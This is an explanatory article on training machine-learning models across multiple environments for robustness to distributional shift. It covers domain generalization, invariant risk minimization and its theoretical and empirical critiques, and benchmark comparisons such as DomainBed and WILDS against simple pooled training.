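# Training on multiple distributions for robustness to distributional shift

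## What does it mean to train on multiple distributions, and why might it work?

Training on multiple distributions means training a machine-learning model on data gathered under several different conditions instead of one, to make it more robust. Developers hope that a model that performs well under all of these conditions will also perform well under new ones. A model trained under only one condition can fail under another. For example, a speech recognizer trained only on clean recordings transcribes noisy speech very badly, and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Similarly, a cleaning robot that learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well could do a lot of harm by using them in an office. If the office has pets, which the robot never encountered in training, it may try to wash them with soap.

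Both examples come from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research agenda on accidents in machine-learning systems. It describes developers who train a model on data from one probability distribution, $p_0$, and then use it on data from another, $p^*$. Distributional shift is the difference between the two. The developers usually have many labelled examples (inputs paired with the correct answers) from $p_0$ and few or none from $p^*$. The agenda's goal is a model that often performs well on $p^*$ anyway and gives some signal when it is performing badly, so that it can fall back on cautious actions or request human input. Without such a signal, a model can give a wrong medical diagnosis with such a high confidence score that nobody checks it.

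### The 2016 proposal and its evidence

The agenda proposes training on multiple distributions in one short paragraph, after reviewing methods with more theory behind them. One of these methods weights each training example $x$ by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. It works only if the relation between input and label is the same under both distributions, which nobody can check without labels from $p^*$. It also becomes unreliable when the distributions are far apart, because a few examples then get very large weights.

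Training on many distributions does not require modeling the shift in this way, but it comes with no guarantee. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes a "hope" that a model which works well on many training distributions at once will also work well on a novel one. It says developers would need a dependable procedure for collecting a representative set of training sets, and would still need to detect situations that the training data did not cover and respond appropriately. It also says it is particularly important to stress-test the model on distributions substantially different from all those in training.

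They offered one example as evidence, a speech recognizer that one of them had helped build. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained a neural network at the Chinese company Baidu on 11,940 hours of English speech. The data combined public collections of read news, audiobooks and telephone conversations with 8,600 hours of Baidu's own recordings. The team added background noise to a random 40% of the utterances, having found that too little noise left the system fragile and too much made training difficult. They compared the system with its predecessor, Deep Speech 1, and with paid human transcribers. The table gives their measurements of the percentage of words each got wrong.

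| Test recordings | Deep Speech 1 | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Canadian accents | 15.01 | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| Commonwealth accents | 28.46 | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| European accents | 31.20 | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Read news, no noise | 6.30 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Read news, real background noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Read news, simulated noise | 80.27 | 45.05 | 31.33 |

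The improvement is large, but it is weak support for the 2016 hope. Deep Speech 2 had more training data than its predecessor and a much deeper network (11 layers against 5), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of varied data from that of a better model. The accent results suggest a general improvement, since errors fell by roughly half in every group, including American and Canadian speakers. The result for real background noise is more interesting because errors fell by about two thirds, but noise still multiplied Deep Speech 2's error rate by 6.5, compared with 3.4 for the human workers. More fundamentally, the training data included both accented and noisy speech, so the test used new recordings but not new kinds of difficulty.

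Amodei and colleagues suspected that the number of speech contexts in the data (speakers, background noises, microphones) matters as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to test this. They instead measured the effect of adding more hours drawn at random from the same mixture. Going from 120 hours to 12,000 cut the error rate from 29.23% to 8.46% on ordinary speech and from 50.97% to 13.59% on noisy speech, but at every size they tried, the noisy error rate stayed between 60% and 75% above the ordinary one.

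### Domain generalization

Statisticians had reached the same problem earlier, through medicine. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), Blanchard, Lee and Scott set out to automate a step in the analysis of flow cytometry data, which are measurements of the physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Before using these measurements to diagnose a disease such as leukemia, a pathologist has to separate the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the other cells by drawing boundaries by hand on a series of scatter plots. Laboratories hold many old samples that experts have already sorted, but the measurements vary from patient to patient for biological and technical reasons, so a classifier fitted to one patient may work badly on the next.

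Each patient is thus an environment, meaning one source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Blanchard and colleagues trained on 10 patients and tested on 25 others. Their classifier took as input both the cell to be classified and the patient's whole unlabelled sample, so its decisions could change with the patient. It misclassified 2.29% of the test patients' cells, compared with 2.32% for a single classifier trained on the merged data of all 10 training patients, a difference of three cells in ten thousand. The team presented the experiment as a proof of concept.

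Two years later, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) named the problem domain generalization in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*. Domain generalization means learning from labelled data from several environments to predict well in an unseen one, with no data from that environment during training. Muandet and colleagues contrasted it with domain adaptation, in which the developer knows the target environment in advance and fits the model to it, typically using unlabelled data from the target. They objected that a hospital would have to repeat the adaptation for every new patient. The 2011 method resembles domain adaptation in that it uses the new patient's unlabelled cells to make predictions, but it needs no retraining. Most later methods predict from each input alone.

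### The formal problem

Write $R^e(f)$ for the expected error, or risk, of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. The developer has data from $N$ training environments, with $n_i$ labelled examples $(x_{ij}, y_{ij})$ from the $i$-th. The obvious thing to do is to pool them, that is, to merge the data and minimize average training error. Machine-learning researchers call this empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write it in a form equivalent to

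$$\min_f \; \frac{\hat R_1(f) + \hat R_2(f) + \dots + \hat R_N(f)}{N},$$

where $\hat R_i(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ over the $n_i$ examples from environment $i$, and the loss measures how far one prediction $f(x_{ij})$ is from the correct label $y_{ij}$. This version gives every environment equal weight, whereas simply merging the files gives larger environments more. The two agree when all environments supply the same number of examples. In both, the predictor receives only the input $x$ and no information about where it came from.

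Pooling is a procedure, and it leaves open what counts as success in a new environment. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two usual answers. One is good average performance over environments drawn from a common source $Q$:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,R^e(f).$$

The other is good performance in the worst environment that could occur, where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all possible environments and not only those in the training data:

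$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

These goals can favour different models. Suppose one diagnostic model errs on 2% of cases in 95 hospitals out of 100 and on 40% in the other five, while a second model errs on 5% everywhere. The first has a lower average error (3.9%) but a much higher worst-case error (40% rather than 5%). Eastwood and colleagues argue that a model that does well on average can do very badly on a large subset of environments, while a model built for the worst case tends to sacrifice accuracy to guard against conditions that rarely arise. As a compromise, they propose minimizing the error that a model stays below in a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of environments. This criterion favours the first diagnostic model when $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the second when $\alpha$ is 0.99.

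The average goal has a well-developed theory. One result that matters in practice comes from *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), which bounds the gap between a predictor's measured error on the training environments and its expected error on a new one. For the class of methods it covers, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training environments. If each patient is an environment, a dataset of a million cells from ten patients has $N = 10$.

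### What can change between environments

How much training on several environments can help depends on what differs between them. The mildest case is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation of label to input stays the same. This largely describes flow cytometry, where the mix of cells varies from patient to patient but the chemical attributes that identify a lymphocyte do not. Muandet and colleagues explain that covariate shift often still causes errors, because a model that cannot represent the true rule exactly can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on where the training inputs lie. For example, a straight line fitted to one part of a curve goes wrong further along. Data from more environments can cover more of the curve.

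Posterior drift, which some authors call concept shift, is harder because the relation between input and label itself changes between environments. Zhu and colleagues give an example from a data set in which several people rated the sentiment of the same sentences. Of the five who read "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life", two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each rater is an environment, no function of the sentence alone can match all of their labels, and collecting more raters will not change that.

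Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the accuracy lost by ignoring a description of the environment, such as a rater's age. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap in probability between the two most likely labels once the description is known, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input make different labels most likely. The best predictor that ignores the description then has an error rate at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$ higher than the best one that uses it. In their experiment on the sentiment data, a language model trained by pooling reached 49.1% accuracy, and one that also received the rater's demographic profile reached 90.5%. That gap looks exceptional, since on product reviews, where the extra information was other texts by the same reviewer, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

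The case that has drawn the most attention lies somewhere between these. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The trained network does well on such pictures but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The relation between the label and one convenient feature, the background, changes across settings, while the relation between the label and the full input stays the same, since a person would label a given photograph the same way in any country.

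Data from several environments can expose such a feature. In the example, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. If equal numbers from each country are merged, the figure is 85%, which looks stable and which a pooled model can exploit. If the two sets are kept separate, the percentage differs between them while the shape of a cow stays the same. For this reason, Arjovsky and colleagues object to the common practice of shuffling data before training. The original data behind MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, came from different writers under different conditions, and shuffling removed the information about what is stable across writers.

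This example suggests two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that variety in the training data helps by itself. If the data includes enough cows on beaches and in barns, grass predicts "cow" less well, so even a model trained on the pooled data gains less by relying on it. Deep Speech 2 is an example of this approach, since its developers mixed all their data together. The second claim is that a training method should also use the record of which example came from which environment, as invariant risk minimization and related methods do.

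### Why something has to stay constant

Neither claim can hold without restrictions on the new environment. For any classifier, however it was trained, there is a conceivable environment in which the correct label always differs from the classifier's output. Every classifier therefore has a worst-case error of 100%, so the worst-case goal gives no basis for choosing between them. Eastwood and colleagues call the worst-case problem impossible to solve unless one limits how environments may differ. The average goal avoids this problem only because it depends on the assumption that new environments come from the same source as the old ones. That assumption may fail for a hospital that buys a type of scanner no training hospital owned.

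Researchers have proposed many candidates for what stays constant, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, observe that methods differ mainly in which one they assume and how they estimate it. Choosing is difficult because an assumption has to be roughly true of real problems and still strong enough to improve predictions (*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, 2021). Constancy may also not be enough. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) adds that methods need coverage, meaning that the training environments must together include every value of the factors that cause the label. For the animal photographs, every sort of cow would have to appear somewhere, though not against every background.

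Having several training environments lets a developer refute some of these assumptions, because a correlation that differs between two environments is not constant. Confirming an assumption is harder, because a correlation can be the same in every training environment and still change elsewhere. If 90% of the cows had stood on grass in both countries, grass would have seemed as reliable a cue as the animal's shape, and nothing in the training data would have shown that it fails for photographs taken on a beach.

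## How do methods such as invariant risk minimization use the differences between environments?

Methods that keep the training environments separate use the differences between them to determine which features a model should ignore. One family tries to make the distribution of the model's internal features the same in every environment. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between environments in how the features vary together. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second network to predict which environment an example came from, and adjusts the features until the predictions fail. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) instead minimizes the error in the training environment where it is highest, aiming for uniformly low error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes group DRO as a method for shifts among groups that the developer has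 already observed, not as a general guarantee.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) builds directly on invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. The earlier method assumes that a label's direct causes produce it in the same way even when other things change. It searches for a set of input variables that predict the label with the same distribution of errors in every environment. This suits a table of measured variables such as age and blood pressure, but not photographs, because no single pixel causes a label and the number of possible sets doubles with each added variable.

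### From the invariant predictor to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to apply the causal idea to features that a neural network learns for itself. They split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The result is an invariant predictor if a single $w$ is optimal in every training environment at once. For the usual loss functions, this means that a given feature value $h$ goes with the same average label everywhere:

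$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h].$$

A representation that keeps the background of an animal photograph fails this test if grass indicates a cow more reliably in one country than in another. One that keeps only the animal's shape passes. So does one that discards the whole image, if cows are equally common in both countries, and IRM therefore also asks for low error:

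$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

This problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimization. Checking one candidate $\Phi$ would require finding the best classifier for each environment, and training a network involves many thousands of candidates.

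Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty. The obvious choice, the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, works badly. If $\Phi$ shrinks an unwanted feature almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous coefficient, so the penalty jumps at exactly the point where the feature disappears. They used the gradient of each environment's error with respect to $w$ instead, which is zero when $w$ is optimal there and changes smoothly. One loophole remained, since scaling $\Phi$ down and $w$ up by the same factor leaves the predictions alone but can shrink the penalty. They closed it by fixing $w$ at the number 1 and letting $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself. The practical version, IRMv1, is

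$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient measures whether multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment $e$. The developer chooses the penalty weight $\lambda$, and setting $\lambda=0$ is equivalent to pooling the environments.

### A worked example

The first example in the IRM paper has two inputs, one a cause of the target and the other an effect of it. In an environment with variance $s$,

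$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,s), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,s), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

There are two training environments, with $s=10$ and $s=20$. $X_2$ is almost a copy of $Y$, so any method that minimizes training error will lean on it. The best linear rule that uses both inputs is

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{s+1}X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1}X_2,$$

which depends on $s$ and so differs between environments. The best rule that uses only $X_1$ is $\hat Y = X_1$ in both.

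The table compares three rules by squared error. The third error column is for a new environment with $s=10$, where $X_2$ is independent noise of variance 1. The last two columns give the gradients that enter the IRMv1 penalty.

| Rule | Error, $s=10$ | Error, $s=20$ | Error, $X_2$ is noise | Gradient, $s=10$ | Gradient, $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling: $\frac{1}{16}X_1+\frac{15}{16}X_2$ | 0.92 | 0.96 | 19.7 | +0.586 | −0.586 |
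| Worst environment: $\frac{1}{21}X_1+\frac{20}{21}X_2$ | 0.93 | 0.95 | 20.0 | +0.907 | 0 |
| Invariant: $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In training, the invariant rule has more than ten times the error of pooling. It has the lower error only if the behaviour of $X_2$ changes, in which case pooling's error rises to about twice that of the invariant rule.

Arjovsky and colleagues use the example to argue against the other families of methods too. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment means fitting the one with $s=20$, which puts slightly more weight on $X_2$ than pooling does. Matching feature distributions fails because the variance of $X_1$, the true cause, doubles between environments. Invariant causal prediction also rejects the correct predictor, $\hat Y = X_1$, because its errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

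IRMv1 can distinguish the rules by their gradients. With $s=10$, the pooled rule's predictions are slightly too large, and multiplying them by 0.985 would reduce the error. With $s=20$, they are slightly too small, and the best multiplier is 1.008. The two gradients cancel in the pooled loss, so training on that loss leaves the rule unchanged. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.343 in each environment. Both gradients are zero for $\hat Y = X_1$. The only other linear rule with no penalty always predicts zero, which doubles the error.

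The penalty is small compared with the difference in training error, so the objective is lower for $\hat Y = X_1$ than for the pooled rule only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. Even then, $\hat Y = X_1$ does not minimize the objective. At $\lambda=41$ both rules give an objective of about 30, while a rule with weights of about 0.61 on $X_1$ and 0.58 on $X_2$ gives about 10.7. The best rule's weight on the spurious input $X_2$ shrinks slowly as $\lambda$ grows. It is still about 0.12 at $\lambda=10{,}000$ and reaches zero only in the limit.

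This behaviour seems to be general. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analysed how a model's reliance on a shortcut changes as the penalty weight increases. They predict that under IRM this reliance mainly shrinks gradually, sometimes with reversals and sudden drops at large weights. A version of CORAL that matches both the averages and the covariances of the features can remove a shortcut completely at a finite weight, while Group DRO may stop improving before the shortcut is fully removed. Their experiments with small networks agreed with these predictions, but large penalties often damaged the useful features too.

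### The Colored MNIST experiment

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task from the MNIST digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so that no model can exceed 75% accuracy from the digit's shape alone. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but a model that relies on colour alone will misclassify most of the test images.

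| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooling on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 comes within about six points of the accuracy of a model given no colour information, even though nobody specified that colour was the problem. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRM team tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept those that performed best when results from the test environment were included, while choosing the settings for pooling arbitrarily. Choosing a model's settings with data from the test environment is called oracle selection, and a real user would not have that data.

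Kamath and colleagues reran the task 100 times with random settings and a squared loss. IRMv1 still clearly beat pooling in test loss across these runs. But when they picked the IRMv1 run that looked best on the training environments, its test loss was notably worse than that of a model that always outputs zero. The experiment shows that IRMv1 can find the invariant features, but not how a user could tell which settings had found them.

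### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if a linear model's input has $d$ dimensions and its representation keeps $r$ of them, then a predictor that is invariant across roughly $d-r+d/r$ training environments is invariant across all environments that the theorem allows. The environments must also differ in sufficiently varied ways, so splitting one data set at random does not meet this condition. With 100 input dimensions and a representation that keeps 10, the formula gives 100 environments. They called this pessimistic, since two environments had been enough in many of their experiments. Two are also enough in the worked example, where the formula gives three. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

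*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM in a model where some features have a fixed relation to a two-valued label, while $d_e$ others, the environmental features, have a relation that varies between environments. The paper assumes unlimited data to separate the effects of the objective from those of sampling error. In the linear case, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, the solution that scores best on the IRM objective relies on environmental features.

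IRM can fail when there are fewer training environments than environmental features. Suppose there are ten environmental features and three training environments. A combination of the features has ten adjustable weights, but making its best coefficient agree across three environments imposes only about three equations, so some combination will pass the invariance test. This combination also lowers the training error because it carries extra information about the label, so IRM selects it over the truly invariant predictor. In a fourth environment, its best coefficient will be different.

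Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear result is more drastic. They constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like the pooled model everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, and distinguishing it from a truly invariant predictor would require an exponentially large sample. In a sufficiently distant environment it matches the pooled model on nearly every input, and if the environmental correlations reverse there strongly enough, nearly all its answers are wrong. A low penalty on the training data therefore cannot guarantee that a nonlinear model will stay invariant in new environments. The result does not prove that ordinary training would produce such a contrived predictor, and the Colored MNIST result suggests that training sometimes does not.

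### Predictors that pass the test without being invariant

IRMv1, the shortcut that made IRM practical, creates a second problem that more environments would not fix. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The digit bit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour bit agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The researchers solved each method's problem exactly, in the limit of very large $\lambda$ for IRMv1. The test loss (half the squared error) was 0.18 for the original two-level IRM, 0.28 for pooling and 0.38 for IRMv1.

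True invariance requires the average label to be the same across environments at each value of the prediction. The IRMv1 penalty depends on only one weighted average per environment, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the first training environment, the IRMv1 solution outputs 0.956 when both bits are $+1$, where the correct average is 0.946. When the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$, it outputs 0.294, where the correct average is 0.385. The first output is too high and the second is too low, and the gradient is zero. The errors also cancel in the second environment, and in any other where the digit is equally reliable. Adding training environments therefore does not change the solution as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each.

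The practical damage in this example is limited because all three solutions make the same yes-or-no decisions. They have equal accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained a standard network on the corresponding images, IRMv1 lost its advantage over pooling. The two had about the same test loss, although the exact solution predicts a higher loss for IRMv1.

A third difficulty is sampling error. In a finite data set, no correlation is exactly equal across environments, even if it is equal in the population. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the strict form of IRMv1 finds the right predictor and changed the agreement rates by half a percentage point or less. After the change, the only solution was to predict zero every time. A moderate $\lambda$ can avoid this, but the predictor then still relies somewhat on the spurious input, as in the worked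 example. Kamath and colleagues also knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

### When IRM should help, and an attempt to repair it

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, reached a more favourable conclusion by considering how the data were generated. They proved that under covariate shift, IRM and pooling arrive at the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. But if an input is an effect of the label, like $X_2$ above, or if a hidden factor influences both the input and the label, pooling stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the right predictor.

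They tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM and pooling performed similarly on the covariate-shift version, and IRM had the lower test error on the other three. In the version with a hidden common factor, however, IRM still erred on 45% of test images, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, while pooling erred on 70%. The theorem also assumes enough environments. If the label depends on $n$ inputs through a polynomial of degree $p$, the number required grows like $n^p$, which is on the order of 10,000 for 100 inputs and a quadratic relation. The favourable and unfavourable theorems are therefore compatible, and in both, IRM's advantage depends on having more environments than most data sets contain.

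This analysis is awkward for the cows and camels example, where the shift is a covariate shift because the labels come from the photographs themselves. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that pooling has a good chance of succeeding on such problems if the data are plentiful and cover the relevant images. They expected invariance to matter more where the label does not come from the input, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

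Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, still defends the principle of invariance in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), but writes that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to pooling "was limited". He adds that the two-level problem is hard to compute and that each label carries too little information to identify an invariant mechanism.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, try to keep IRM's principle while changing its formula. With squared loss, IRMv1's penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y] = \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi^2]$ in each environment. Huh and Baidya attribute IRMv1's failure to this condition, because both sides can change from one environment to the next and still match. Their alternative, MRI, requires $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$ itself to be equal across environments. For linear models, this removes every spurious feature if there are more environments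 than spurious dimensions. The result of Rosenfeld and colleagues needs a similar number of environments but stronger assumptions about the data.

On the original Colored MNIST task, with an ordinary penalty, MRI reached 63% test accuracy and IRMv1 only 23%. When Huh and Baidya enforced the constraints with a more stable optimization method, MRI reached 65% and IRMv1 66%, so much of IRMv1's low accuracy on this task came from the optimization. MRI still led on a second set of artificial images (86% against 77%), but on two collections of photographs, neither method did significantly better than pooling.

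MRI also requires the labels to have the same distribution in every environment, which IRM does not. The worked example violates this assumption, because the variance of $Y$ is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. For the correct rule, $\hat Y = X_1$, the quantity $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$ is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, so this rule violates MRI's constraint. The best linear rule that satisfies the constraint always predicts zero.

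## Do these methods beat simply pooling the data?

On standard benchmarks, methods that use environment labels rarely beat pooling by more than a couple of points, and IRM usually does slightly worse than pooling. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the methods and how much to the benchmarks.

Before 2020, published results were hard to compare because each team used its own data sets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed and ran nine methods on seven image data sets. Two are variants of MNIST, one with coloured digits and the other with rotated ones. The other five contain pictures of objects and animals. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and in Terra Incognita they are the locations where the pictures were taken.

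Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment, and ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average test accuracy over the seven data sets for six of the methods, under three ways of choosing the settings. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) matches feature distributions across environments, as CORAL does, but measures the mismatch differently.

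| Method | Chosen on data from the training environments | Chosen on a held-out training environment | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

No method beat pooling by a full point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. When settings were chosen on the training environments, the best method, CORAL, beat pooling by 0.2 points. IRM trailed pooling by one point, mostly because of DomainNet, the largest data set, where IRM scored 35.7% and pooling scored 41.2%. On the other six data sets, IRM averaged 71.1% and pooling averaged 71.3%.

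Pooling also beat the best previously published results on all four data sets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. On PACS, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. They attributed this to a larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation (randomly changing the crop and colour of training images), and said the same improvements might also help competing methods. But in their own comparison every method had these advantages, so earlier claims of progress probably came partly from comparisons with weak baselines.

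### Choosing a model's settings

Most of these methods have settings the developer must choose, such as the weight of IRM's penalty. In ordinary machine learning, the developer chooses them by setting aside some of the training data and keeping the model that scores best on it. On Colored MNIST this defeats the purpose of IRM, because the model with the highest accuracy in the training environments will be one that relies on colour.

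On Colored MNIST in DomainBed, IRM scored 51.8% and pooling 52.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the training environments, but IRM scored 70.2% and pooling 58.5% with oracle selection. These scores are averages over tests on each of the three environments, so they are not comparable with the original IRM result. Across all the datasets, IRM has a small lead under oracle selection, but without Colored MNIST it is about 1.8 points behind pooling.

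A developer could instead hold out an entire training environment and choose the settings that work best there. This gave every method a lower average than the ordinary procedure, although it seems closer to the real problem. On Colored MNIST, one environment is already reserved for the test, so holding out another leaves only one for training, and IRM has no differences between environments to use. IRM scored 36.3% and pooling scored 34.2%.

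Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They considered oracle selection invalid for benchmarking and let each method be checked against the test environment only 20 times, once per random setting. Even limited access can distort a comparison. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much oracle selection adds on two large image collections, DomainNet and NICO++. The gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points, and the upper end exceeds most of the differences between methods in DomainBed. The gain shrank by 35% to 79% when one choice of settings had to serve three test environments at once.

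### Later benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their data sets were realistic. They pointed out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) collected practical shifts like these in the benchmark *WILDS*.

One of its data sets consists of Amazon product reviews. Each reviewer is an environment, and the model has to predict star ratings for reviewers who were not in the training data. On the official leaderboard, as Zhu and colleagues quote it, pooling has an average accuracy of 72.0%, CORAL 71.1% and IRM 70.3%. The leaderboard also gives the tenth percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which is 54.2% for pooling and 52.4% for IRM. This measure is closer to the worst-case goal that motivates IRM, so IRM's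 lower score is not just a result of measuring averages.

Pooling has also improved. Teterwak and colleagues (2025) tuned it further in *ERM++* and reported that the tuned version outperformed earlier pooled baselines and all recent competing methods on DomainBed.

A May 2026 benchmark is somewhat more favourable to specialized methods. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pooling with eight methods designed for models that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and chose all settings on the training environments. The table gives average accuracy on four problems for pooling and three of the eight methods. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the test environment itself, which serves as a rough ceiling.

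| Problem | Pooling | JAT | MBCD | MOOSA | Trained on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video, sound) | 68.9 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults under four operating conditions (vibration, sound) | 69.9 | 70.9 | 69.1 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

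Dong and colleagues call the gains over pooling marginal and stress that no method is best on every problem. MBCD is the best method on the kitchen data and the worst of the nine on motor faults. "Marginal" seems too harsh for MOOSA, though, which beats pooling by 8.3 points on motor faults and has a higher average in all ten combinations of problem and input type that they tested with several training environments.

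We can learn little from MOOSA's gains about the value of environment labels, because it trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one type of input from another, that help it combine video with sound. JAT is more relevant, because like DANN it trains features that do not reveal the environment. It also beat pooling in all ten combinations, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. This is some evidence that using differences between environments can help, although it comes from one benchmark and one type of model. Dong and colleagues did not test IRM.

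### Can the benchmarks reveal a difference?

Most networks in these comparisons start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the test environment also consists of photographs, it may not really be unseen.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of training on pooled data: fine-tuning the whole pretrained network, and freezing it and training only the last layer. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, the frozen network did better, with 67.9% against 65.5%, even though it makes much less use of the training environments. On the sketches in PACS, which look least like ImageNet, it did far worse, with 45.9% against 77.1%. In most cases, the more a test environment resembled ImageNet, the better the frozen network did relative to the fine-tuned one. Yu and colleagues conclude that test accuracy in many of these experiments comes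 mainly from the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features, which may explain part of the pattern, but the scores would still depend heavily on pretraining.

They then reran ten methods, starting from networks pretrained on images without labels. With this pretraining, the frozen network no longer had an advantage. They also tested each model on two environments at once for the two largest data sets. The table gives average accuracy over five data sets for four of the methods.

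| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | ResNet-50, pretrained without labels | Vision transformer, pretrained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

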